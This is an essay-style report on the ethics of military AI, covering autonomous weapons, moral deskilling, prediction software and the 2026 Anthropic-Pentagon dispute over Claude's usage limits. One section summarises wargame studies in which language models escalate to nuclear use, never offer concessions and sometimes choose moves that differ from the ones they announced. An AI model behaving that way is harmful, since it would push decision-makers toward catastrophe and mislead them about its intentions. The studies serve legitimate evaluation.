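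The rivalry argument is more troubling for weapons that choose their own targets than for robots that carry water and wounded men, where mutual restraint isn't obviously desirable. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, warned that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refused to. Suppose states A and B must each choose between restraint, where a person approves every attack, and automation, where weapons attack without approval. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each state.

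| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A automates | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores one point more by automating, whatever B does, and B scores one point more by automating, whatever A does. Both therefore automate and score 2, although both would score 3 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone can therefore accept that autonomous weapons make the world worse and still argue that no state should be the only one to give them up.

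The argument depends on the scores. If autonomous weapons often attack the wrong targets, including their own side, the score for automating alone might be 2.5 instead of 4. A would then do best to show restraint if it expected B to do the same, and the two states would mainly need a reason to trust each other. Replicator's failures in exercises suggest that the advantage of automating can be smaller than advocates hope. A state that keeps human approval may also find good countermeasures, such as jamming and decoys, which would raise its score of 1.

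Whether the states choose only once also matters. Suppose they choose every year and, if B catches A cheating, both automate from then on. A gains one point for each year it cheats undetected and loses one for each year afterwards. Over a ten-year horizon, cheating leaves A 8 points worse off than keeping the agreement if B catches it after one year, but 4 points better off if B takes seven years.

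Mutual restraint could hold if automating brings only a modest advantage, each side can detect cheating quickly, and neither expects a decisive war soon. Ukraine doesn't meet the last condition, since a country that could lose a war next year has little reason to give up an advantage for benefits ten years away. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and never used it against each other's troops, partly because each expected retaliation. Gas attacks are hard to hide, but cheating on a limit on autonomous drones would be harder to detect, because a drone that needs human approval to attack may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which an army can change overnight.

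States might do better with limits that an opponent can observe, such as keeping large groups of attack drones away from a border. They can also reach agreements when neither side sees much to gain from cheating. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although neither could check the other's computers, both had reason to fear a nuclear war that no person had decided to start.

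Even when a rival abandons restraint, a state doesn't have to copy everything the rival does. If Russian drones attacked anyone moving in a district, Ukraine would need a way to shoot them down. It would gain much less from sending its own drones to attack anyone moving on the Russian side, and the law would still forbid such attacks.

### Does safety for soldiers make war easier to start?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight a war and pay for it will think carefully before they agree to one. If that is right, a government that can send machines will hear fewer objections at home, and may fight wars it would otherwise avoid.

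Remotely piloted drones already let some governments kill without risking a pilot's life. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 51 American drone strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush and 373 under Barack Obama. The US rarely sent soldiers or crewed aircraft to attack there, so many of these strikes probably wouldn't have happened without drones. But the annual count fell from 128 in 2010 to 3 in 2016, even though the pilots were just as safe. Low risk made the campaign possible, but other factors, such as Pakistani protests, stricter rules and the number of available targets, must have affected its size.

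Low risk to soldiers has also weakened a legal check. Under the War Powers Resolution, an American president must end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them or extends the deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in bombing Libya didn't count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. The attacks had killed more than 60 people by early November, but the administration said the boats' crews couldn't endanger the Americans, who were launching drones from distant ships.

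Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it made a big difference that nobody had been on board. A 2022 study by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in war games retaliated less forcefully for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. So governments may use force more often but escalate less when they lose a machine.

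This evidence applies best to small attacks on opponents who can't retaliate. Militants in Pakistan had almost no air defences, whereas a state that invaded a well-armed neighbour with a robot army would risk missile strikes on its own cities. The drone strikes also didn't require anyone to hold territory. But remotely piloted aircraft need many trained people, which limits how many aircraft an air force can keep flying. If one operator could supervise 50 autonomous machines, a government could start much larger campaigns than it could with remotely piloted drones.

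Casualties don't restrain every government. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, and a few thousand more seem unlikely to change its mind. Restraint can also be a mistake. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the US was very reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the following spring, when hundreds of thousands of people were murdered. It might have intervened if it could have sent robots instead of soldiers.

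A more serious problem with the objection is that it would mean keeping soldiers in danger as hostages for their government's good behaviour. Nobody would take away soldiers' body armour to make politicians more careful. If a president can avoid a vote in Congress because American forces face little risk, Congress could change the law so that a vote depends on how many people the attacks may kill on either side.

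Replacing soldiers could make an attack easier for the other side, too. NATO keeps troops from several countries in the Baltic states partly because an invasion would kill some of them, and their governments would then find it hard to stay out. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker praised an American concept for a "largely unmanned tripwire" on NATO's eastern flank, with missile defences and long-range weapons. These might stop an invasion more effectively than a small garrison. But if the first American losses were all robots, a president who wanted to stay out of the war could do so more easily.

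### Who bears the risk instead?

Protecting soldiers can put civilians in more danger. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO at first kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, where many Serbian air defences couldn't reach them. It lost no aircrew in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. On 14 April, NATO pilots mistook a convoy of refugees near Djakovica for military vehicles and bombed it, killing about 70 people. The pilots might have recognised the refugees' tractors if they had flown lower.

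This case is a better argument against fighting from a distance than against using machines. A small drone can fly low and wait because, as Arkin argued, an army can more readily risk losing a machine than a soldier. Soldiers can fairly claim that they shouldn't have to accept unlimited danger to spare civilians, but an army can't claim the same for a $20,000 machine. Replacing soldiers with machines should therefore raise the standard of care for civilians. Armies may not accept that higher standard, especially when they have few machines or the machines are expensive.

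Replacing soldiers with robots also means losing some of the good that soldiers do. An infantry squad that enters a village can warn people, bandage the wounded and ask who is in the cellar. A robot with a machine gun can do little of this. An army with fewer soldiers could therefore be unable to look after the people around a position it destroys.

Another danger is that an enemy unable to reach any soldiers may attack drone factories, power stations or the towns where operators live. Operators are lawful targets wherever they work, and some live in ordinary suburbs. The enemy would be to blame for any unlawful attack on civilians, but a government that moves its fighters to a base beside a city still makes such attacks more likely.

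### Killing without being at risk

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale (not the Kahn of the West Point study), raises a different objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Enemy soldiers have often done nothing to deserve death. They may be conscripts, or may sincerely believe their government's lies. Kahn holds that soldiers may kill them anyway because each side threatens the other, so both are acting in self-defence. A side that faces no danger loses that justification. It then needs a reason more like the one police need, and police may not shoot people merely because of the uniform they wear.

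The usual reply is that people may also kill in defence of others. A Russian soldier who fires mortars at a Ukrainian town threatens its residents, even if he faces only a robot. A hidden sniper may be in very little danger, but few people think this alone makes his shots murder.

Some philosophers reject Kahn's starting point. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause don't gain a right to kill by exposing themselves to danger, any more than a bank robber gains a right to shoot the guards who shoot at him. On this view, defenders may use robots to kill invaders even if the robots' operators are not at risk.

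Robots haven't removed the risk to Ukraine's forces. The robots' operators and mechanics often work near the front, where Ukraine still has infantry. The enemy can also destroy the machines that protect an army. According to the Ukrainian ministry, when Russia loses ground robots, it must more often use armoured vehicles or soldiers to carry supplies.

Kahn's argument is more persuasive when a powerful state kills people who can't harm anyone on its side, now or later. It is also a good reason to change how states use riskless weapons. News Anyway mentions several reported cases of Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots. If a machine can safely take a soldier prisoner, and delay doesn't endanger anyone else, it is hard to justify killing him instead. Most lawyers don't think the law of war generally requires soldiers to capture rather than kill, although the Red Cross's 2009 guidance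 leans toward such a requirement.

### Soldiers who refuse

A government that wants to use its army against its own people needs soldiers who will obey. In April 1961, four French generals seized power in Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. The August 1991 coup in Moscow also failed after members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

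Replacing soldiers with machines reduces the number of people who could refuse an unlawful order. Suppose each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing. If the order requires 30 soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses is 96%. If it requires three operators with ten robots each, the chance falls to 27%. Real soldiers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. One refusal may not stop an attack, but it can delay it, warn the victims or encourage others to refuse.

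Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has never been a reliable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army sent them under other officers. Soldiers also carry out most coups, so a government might reasonably trust machines more than a disloyal regiment. But a coup by a regiment needs hundreds of people to take part or let it happen, while one with robots might need only the few who control their software and communications.

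Engineers could program the robots to refuse certain orders, such as firing on a crowd. That would help against a rogue officer but do little against whoever has the authority to change the program. In a coup, that person is likely to be one of the plotters or somebody they have threatened.

No army described here is close to doing without people. Britain intends to keep its regulars, and even Biletskyi's figure of 80% would leave a fifth of the infantry at the front. Robots also need people to repair and load them, and those people can refuse orders too. But the protection this offers depends on how many people it takes to carry out an order, so it weakens long before the last soldier leaves. A country could restore some of it by requiring separate approval from the military and a civilian court before armed robots could operate at home, and by giving the military and the court separate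 keys, both of which the weapons need to fire.

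## What does machine assistance do to soldiers and commanders?

An army can keep all its soldiers and still let machines do much of their thinking. Advocates of augmentation hope that a person will continue to judge each attack and be accountable for it, with better information.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a team of a person and a machine a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half man, half horse. The machine combines data from many sensors, reacts quickly and strikes precisely, while the person handles surprises and moral dilemmas. His example is an automatic gun that US forces have used since 2010 against rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without an operator, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to avoid hitting friendly forces.

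French gives an example of what a person can add. In Somalia in 1992, US Marine colonel Michael Campbell received orders to destroy three enemy tanks outside a poor settlement. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned towards it. His superiors and his own men shouted for him to attack, but something made him hesitate, and he refused. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. The crews had left during the night, and the children had been playing inside.

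A classifier would have labelled the tanks correctly, and that wouldn't have saved the children. But French also asks how much harder it would have been for Campbell to wait if a targeting system had marked the tanks as urgent threats. (This is a single story, and officers who hesitated in front of tanks with real crews may not have lived to tell theirs.)

### When the machine directs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect software to direct people in many human-machine teams, rather than the reverse. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

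Their reason is mostly technical. Computers are good at some tasks that people find hard, such as turning thousands of reports into a list of priorities, but bad at many that people find easy, such as crossing a muddy field or clearing a building. It is therefore often easier to replace the person who makes decisions than the person who does the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software chooses where to store goods so as to save time, and workers couldn't find anything without handheld devices that tell them where to go.

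Artillery fits this pattern well, because people tow and load the guns while software can choose the targets. So does a warship, where people service the engines while software plots the route and ranks incoming threats. Infantry could fit it too once soldiers wear headsets that mark threats. The software would use drone and satellite data that a sergeant can't see, so a sergeant who overruled it might endanger his squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to become, in effect, an order, even if no general decides to put it in command.

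The pattern fits less well when the goal itself is unclear. A patrol has to work out whether a shouting man at a checkpoint is a threat or a father trying to reach a hospital, and it learns much of what it needs by talking to him. The engineering argument has also become slightly weaker since 2023, because ground robots now carry many of the supplies at the Ukrainian front, physical work that Sparrow and Henschke expected people to keep. However, the Pentagon's latest targeting doctrine describes a possible use of AI in which it initiates actions while people monitor it, which is close to a minotaur.

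Sparrow and Henschke think minotaurs could win battles and save soldiers' lives, but they take two objections seriously. One comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools. A machine can't respect a soldier's freedom, so it can only use him. The other comes from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them. A machine's power looks arbitrary because it can't take part in giving and answering reasons.

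Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. This reply seems to overlook that a lieutenant can ask her colonel why the bridge matters, and that the colonel may have to justify the losses afterwards. If the colonel merely passes on what the software recommended, the lieutenant has nobody to ask. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that it is wrong to let machines send people to their deaths. They add that anyone who thinks a machine shouldn't give people orders will find it hard to explain why a machine may kill them.

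### Losing the habit of judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor described a slower danger in a 2013 paper on the future of military virtue. She calls it moral deskilling, by analogy with the way factory machinery made craftsmen's skills unnecessary. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good moral judgement is a skill, and knowing the rules isn't enough to have it.
2. People acquire it through repeated practice in situations that call for it.
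3. Machines that handle those situations take away the practice.
4. So soldiers may lose their moral judgement, or never develop it, and then be unable to supervise the machines.

The danger of relying too much on the software is greatest for junior officers. A colonel who made decisions without it for 20 years can check its advice against that experience, but a lieutenant who has always had the software can't. French cites a study in which senior doctors mostly trusted their own judgement over an AI system's, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to it. An army that relies on senior officers to catch the software's mistakes may lose that safeguard as officers who have always used the software are promoted.

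There is some evidence of deskilling in medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

Aviation research suggests that thinking skills fade sooner than physical ones. In a 2014 study, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display.

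None of this research measured moral judgement, which would be hard to measure because errors about proportionality can't be identified as clearly as missed adenomas. The evidence supports Vallor's conclusion only if moral skill fades as other skills do. A pilot who has forgotten how to navigate may care about her passengers as much as ever. But a soldier who still cares about civilians could be out of practice at noticing when an attack threatens them.

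Vallor accepts that technology can also build moral skill. Software could show a lieutenant twenty past strikes and have her decide on each before revealing what happened. She would meet more hard cases in a week than in months of ordinary duty. But this training takes time, and armies buy tools like Maven largely to save time.

### Tools that nobody can see inside

Supervising a machine is harder when nobody can say how it reaches its answers. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if its users lack the time or training to follow its workings, and opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, could follow them. Wood and Rebera think large machine-learning systems are usually both.

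A commander can learn how such a tool behaves, even though she can't learn why it labelled a particular coach a troop carrier. She can learn which tasks it does well, when it has failed, and what its output looks like near its limits. Wood and Rebera compare her to an animal handler, who can't inspect the animal's brain but notices small signs that something is wrong.

They think the software's explanations can help her decide where to use it and for how long. But the value of an explanation depends on what its reader already understands, and she can't learn from it whether she ought to attack a lawful target. Their example is an enemy soldier who is bathing or sunning himself. Some soldiers would spare him, much as Orwell spared a man who was holding up his trousers.

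Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited supply that stress and fatigue use up. They argue that a commander should use an opaque system only if she expects to run out of judgement without it, and only after considering more predictable software and help from her staff. Suppose an enemy is massing forces on her border, and she can handle the present threats but not a second front as well. If one opens, she might let the software sort the surveillance footage, or let it run the whole targeting cycle, but only against incoming missiles and drones. If she can't be trusted to judge her own limits, her superior should decide.

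The comparison with an animal handler has a weakness, because a commander may not be able to develop the same reliable intuition about software. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded that it is reliable only where situations contain regular clues and people can learn from feedback. A dog handler has both, but a commander may never find out that a strike hit the wrong house. Engineers may also retrain the software every few weeks, which in effect gives her a different system to learn.

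People are also poor judges of their own exhaustion. In a sleep experiment published in 2003, volunteers who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks kept getting worse at mental tests, yet reported feeling only slightly sleepy. A fixed limit on hours might therefore protect civilians better than relying on a commander to be honest with herself about her fatigue. Wood and Rebera do accept such rules as a check on intuition.

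One proposed answer to deskilling is that officers will keep practising their judgement if they delegate to machines only when they must. An officer who follows this rule will have almost no capacity for judgement left at the end of any day on which she delegated. This preserves her skills but leaves her unprepared for an attack at midnight. Proponents also concede that they have no sure remedy when the same task is always the first to be delegated.

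### Can software tell a government whether to fight?

Governments may also want a machine's advice on whether to go to war. One traditional condition for a just war is a reasonable prospect of success, because a war that can't succeed destroys lives for nothing. Under a newer principle, states should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Applying either one seems to require a probability, which prediction software provides.

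Human forecasters have a poor record of predicting how wars will go. In February 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Kyiv to fall within days. Software can process more data than human experts can and has no desire for revenge. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) accepts these advantages but argues that software's apparent suitability for war is mostly an illusion.

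His main reason is that success means something different in each war. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Past wars are therefore hard to compare, and software can't easily learn from them what counts as winning. Some causes of victory, such as morale and luck, are also hard to measure. There are also few wars to learn from. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic database, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, compared with the millions of labelled frames available for recognising equipment.

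Renic worries even more that leaders who are given a number will be less likely to ask what the war is for. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and paid too little attention to the country's history and politics. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, good software would probably have correctly predicted a quick military victory. But Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets later appeared there.

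This doesn't rule out narrower uses. A government could define three possible aims and ask for a separate forecast of each, or ask how soon its air-defence missiles would run out. The answers would make some reckless plans harder to defend. Choosing between the aims would still be a political decision, and Renic wants leaders to leave enough time to argue about it.

### Language models in simulated crises

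In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

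| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a player took a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear option into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes give all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, which contradicts his main text.)

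Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. That would be a serious fault in an adviser, because a leader whose advisers never suggest a concession may not think of one. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

There are good reasons to doubt that the models would behave this way in a real crisis. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Players won by gaining territory, and some instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may simply have played the game as described. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios might explain part of GPT-5.2's change. No human players took the same test, so it is unclear whether generals would have conceded more.

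A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It put single questions to eight models, including 76 scenarios about escalation. In those scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this one asked for a single recommendation, while the other let crises run for up to 40 turns against an opponent who hit back.

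Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official could therefore repeat a question until the model gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once, and can show the president only that one.

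Consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers. This study didn't compare the models with people either. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did, using a US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

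### Approving deaths from a distance

Moral injury is the harm people suffer when they do, or fail to prevent, something they believe is deeply wrong, and then lose trust in their own or others' ability to do what is right. It doesn't require physical danger, so distance gives little protection. A drone crew may watch a man for weeks, see him with his children, kill him, and then count the bodies on a screen.

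In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, lower than most estimates for troops who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. But a person can have either this disorder or moral injury without the other. No published study appears to examine people who approve large numbers of targets recommended by software.

Machine assistance may not spare soldiers and commanders guilt. Following Sara Gaines, who has written on military triage, French doubts that battlefield medics would feel less guilt if an AI system decided which of the wounded to treat first, because a medic might still wonder whether she should have overruled it. Survivors often feel guilty even when they had no alternative.

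An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour and later learns that one was a clinic could feel the same. He might also feel betrayed by whoever gave him 45 seconds to decide on each. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of Vietnam, considered betrayal by people in authority central to moral injury.

If the software did remove the guilt, that wouldn't be wholly good. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. An officer who feels that the software killed the patients in the clinic also has less reason to check the next target more carefully. But an army has no right to rely on its officers' suffering to prevent mistakes. It could give them more time for each target, which would also protect the people they might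 kill.

### Can a soldier consent to an implant?

Armies can also enhance soldiers' bodies, so far mainly with drugs. In April 2002 an American pilot in Afghanistan mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise, killing four. He and the pilot flying with him had taken amphetamines that the US Air Force issued for long missions. Their lawyers partly blamed the drug, but the Air Force denied that it was a cause. Under the consent form, pilots could decline the pills, but a commander could then declare them unfit for the mission.

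That is a weak form of consent, because refusing could damage a pilot's career. Sparrow and Henschke's point about enlistment helps only a little. Volunteers agree in advance to danger and discipline, and perhaps to vaccines, but conscripts don't agree even to that. It is hard to argue that either group has agreed to a brain implant. Unlike pills, which a pilot can stop taking, an implant stays in a soldier's body after she leaves the army.

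An army could offer implants only to volunteers, have doctors outside the chain of command obtain their consent, promise that refusal won't affect promotion, and pay for removal and lifelong care. Those terms would deal with pressure from officers but do less about pressure from comrades, who may feel safer beside someone with the implant.

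## May an AI company limit military use of its models?

Soldiers have little freedom to refuse the tools their army gives them, but the companies that make those tools have more, and some have used it. Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every military contractor.

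### Google's pledge

Google supplied Maven with software that recognised objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

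Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out weapons. By the end of 2025, its Gemini model had become the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI.

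### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

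In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

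On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

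On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The military continued to use Claude in the war in Iran.

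The two sides still describe the refusal differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court found only the two restrictions. The appeals court that later ruled for the government also found only those two, according to extracts from its opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

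### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Under the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, and the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

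The clause on weapons is only as strict as the Pentagon's own rules, which don't require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon decides that a weapon needs no human control, the clause doesn't apply to that weapon. Running the models only in the cloud may limit military use more, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre. But a cloud model could still choose targets for drones that stay connected.

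In a message to Anthropic staff that the press obtained, Amodei called rival OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Anthropic's own limits also had a serious weakness. The California court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see military users' prompts. Its contract had stricter wording than OpenAI's, but OpenAI may have a better chance of noticing violations.

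### Two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the D.C. Circuit's is enough to keep Claude out of military systems.

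Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

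The Pentagon has stated that it has "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Maven. But when Michael was asked in November whether the department used Claude at all, he said only that it didn't for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as finding weaknesses in software, for which several agencies have wanted Anthropic's Mythos model.

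### Should elected governments decide?

The case against Anthropic begins with democracy. Voters can remove the people who control their armed forces, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If his company may forbid uses that the law allows, it makes policy for every unit that relies on its model. Other companies may forbid different things, so a commander whose systems contain five companies' models would have to follow all five sets of rules. People with worse motives could also use the same power. For example, a chief executive who owned factories in an enemy country could forbid the use of his software in any war against it, and people who admire Anthropic's refusal need to explain why his would be wrong.

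Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's position was close to a veto. He said its leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is right, the Pentagon had a good reason to reject the terms, because there would be no time for a phone call during a missile attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms.

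A limit that both sides know before they sign differs from an approval that a commander needs during a battle. With the first, the government may lose one tool, but it still decides how to use force, because it can turn the offer down and buy from someone else. This distinction also settles the case of the man with the factories. He may refuse to sell, however bad his reasons, but he may not take the contract and then switch off the software when the war starts.

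The answer weakens if only one company can supply what the army needs, because the army would have to go without if it turned the offer down. But democracies can deal with that by law. Congress can require companies to supply the state, with conditions and compensation, and has partly done so in the Defense Production Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a company to drop its terms of use or retrain a model. Voters could judge such a law at the next election, which they can hardly do with a three-day ultimatum in a private meeting.

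### Where the law is silent or secret

The Pentagon's offer of "all lawful uses" is a reasonable standard for many purposes. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, for example, so a supplier does not need to repeat that ban in its terms.

But few legal rules cover the two uses Anthropic refused. No treaty limits how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, and the Pentagon decides for itself what level of human judgement is "appropriate".

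The law on domestic surveillance has a similar gap. The US government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet its agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without one. Agencies used to be limited in how much of this data they could use, because people had to read it. If an analyst needs two hours to combine one person's movements, purchases and posts into a file, files on a million people would take 1,000 analysts about a year. A language model could compile them in days, so agencies could monitor far more people without any change in the law.

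Secrecy makes a standard of "all lawful uses" harder to rely on. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, and the department later withdrew the advice. A company that had agreed to that standard would have been bound by a legal opinion it wasn't allowed to read.

Defenders of the Pentagon's position can rightly reply that Congress should fill these gaps and that a chief executive is a poor substitute for it. But until Congress acts, a company still has to decide whether to help. Even if the law allows the state to do something, it doesn't follow that a particular supplier ought to take part.

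### Refusing to take part

The second position holds that people who knowingly supply the means for a wrong share responsibility for it, so they may refuse to supply them. This doesn't require a company to claim authority over the army. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the pesticide Zyklon B to Nazi concentration camps. The product had an ordinary use, killing lice, and Tesch's own government wanted the sales. The court held him responsible because he knew that the camps were using it to kill people. Nothing in the dispute with Anthropic is comparable to that crime, but the case shows that a seller can be responsible even when a government approves of the sale and the product has innocent uses.

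A supplier's responsibility depends on what it knows and how directly its product contributes to what the buyer does. A baker who sells bread to a garrison contributes far less to the garrison's actions than a chemist who makes its poison gas. A general-purpose model can be like the bread when it drafts a supply order and like the gas when it picks out people to kill. Restrictions on use let a company sell the model for the first use but not the second, which neither the baker nor the chemist can do so easily.

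Critics of this position doubt that a corporation has a conscience, and a public refusal can benefit its investors and brand. However, the people who run the company have consciences, and they would share responsibility for what they sold. Mixed motives also do not necessarily make its reasons bad. A better objection is that conscience covers only one's own participation. Anthropic's directors may refuse to help build an autonomous weapon, but their scruples do not give anyone else a reason to stop building one.

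### If a rival steps in

OpenAI agreed soon after Anthropic refused, but a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests why refusing can matter even when someone else will do the work. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job researching chemical weapons. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who looks only at results would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooks how much it matters to George that he would be the one working on the weapons.

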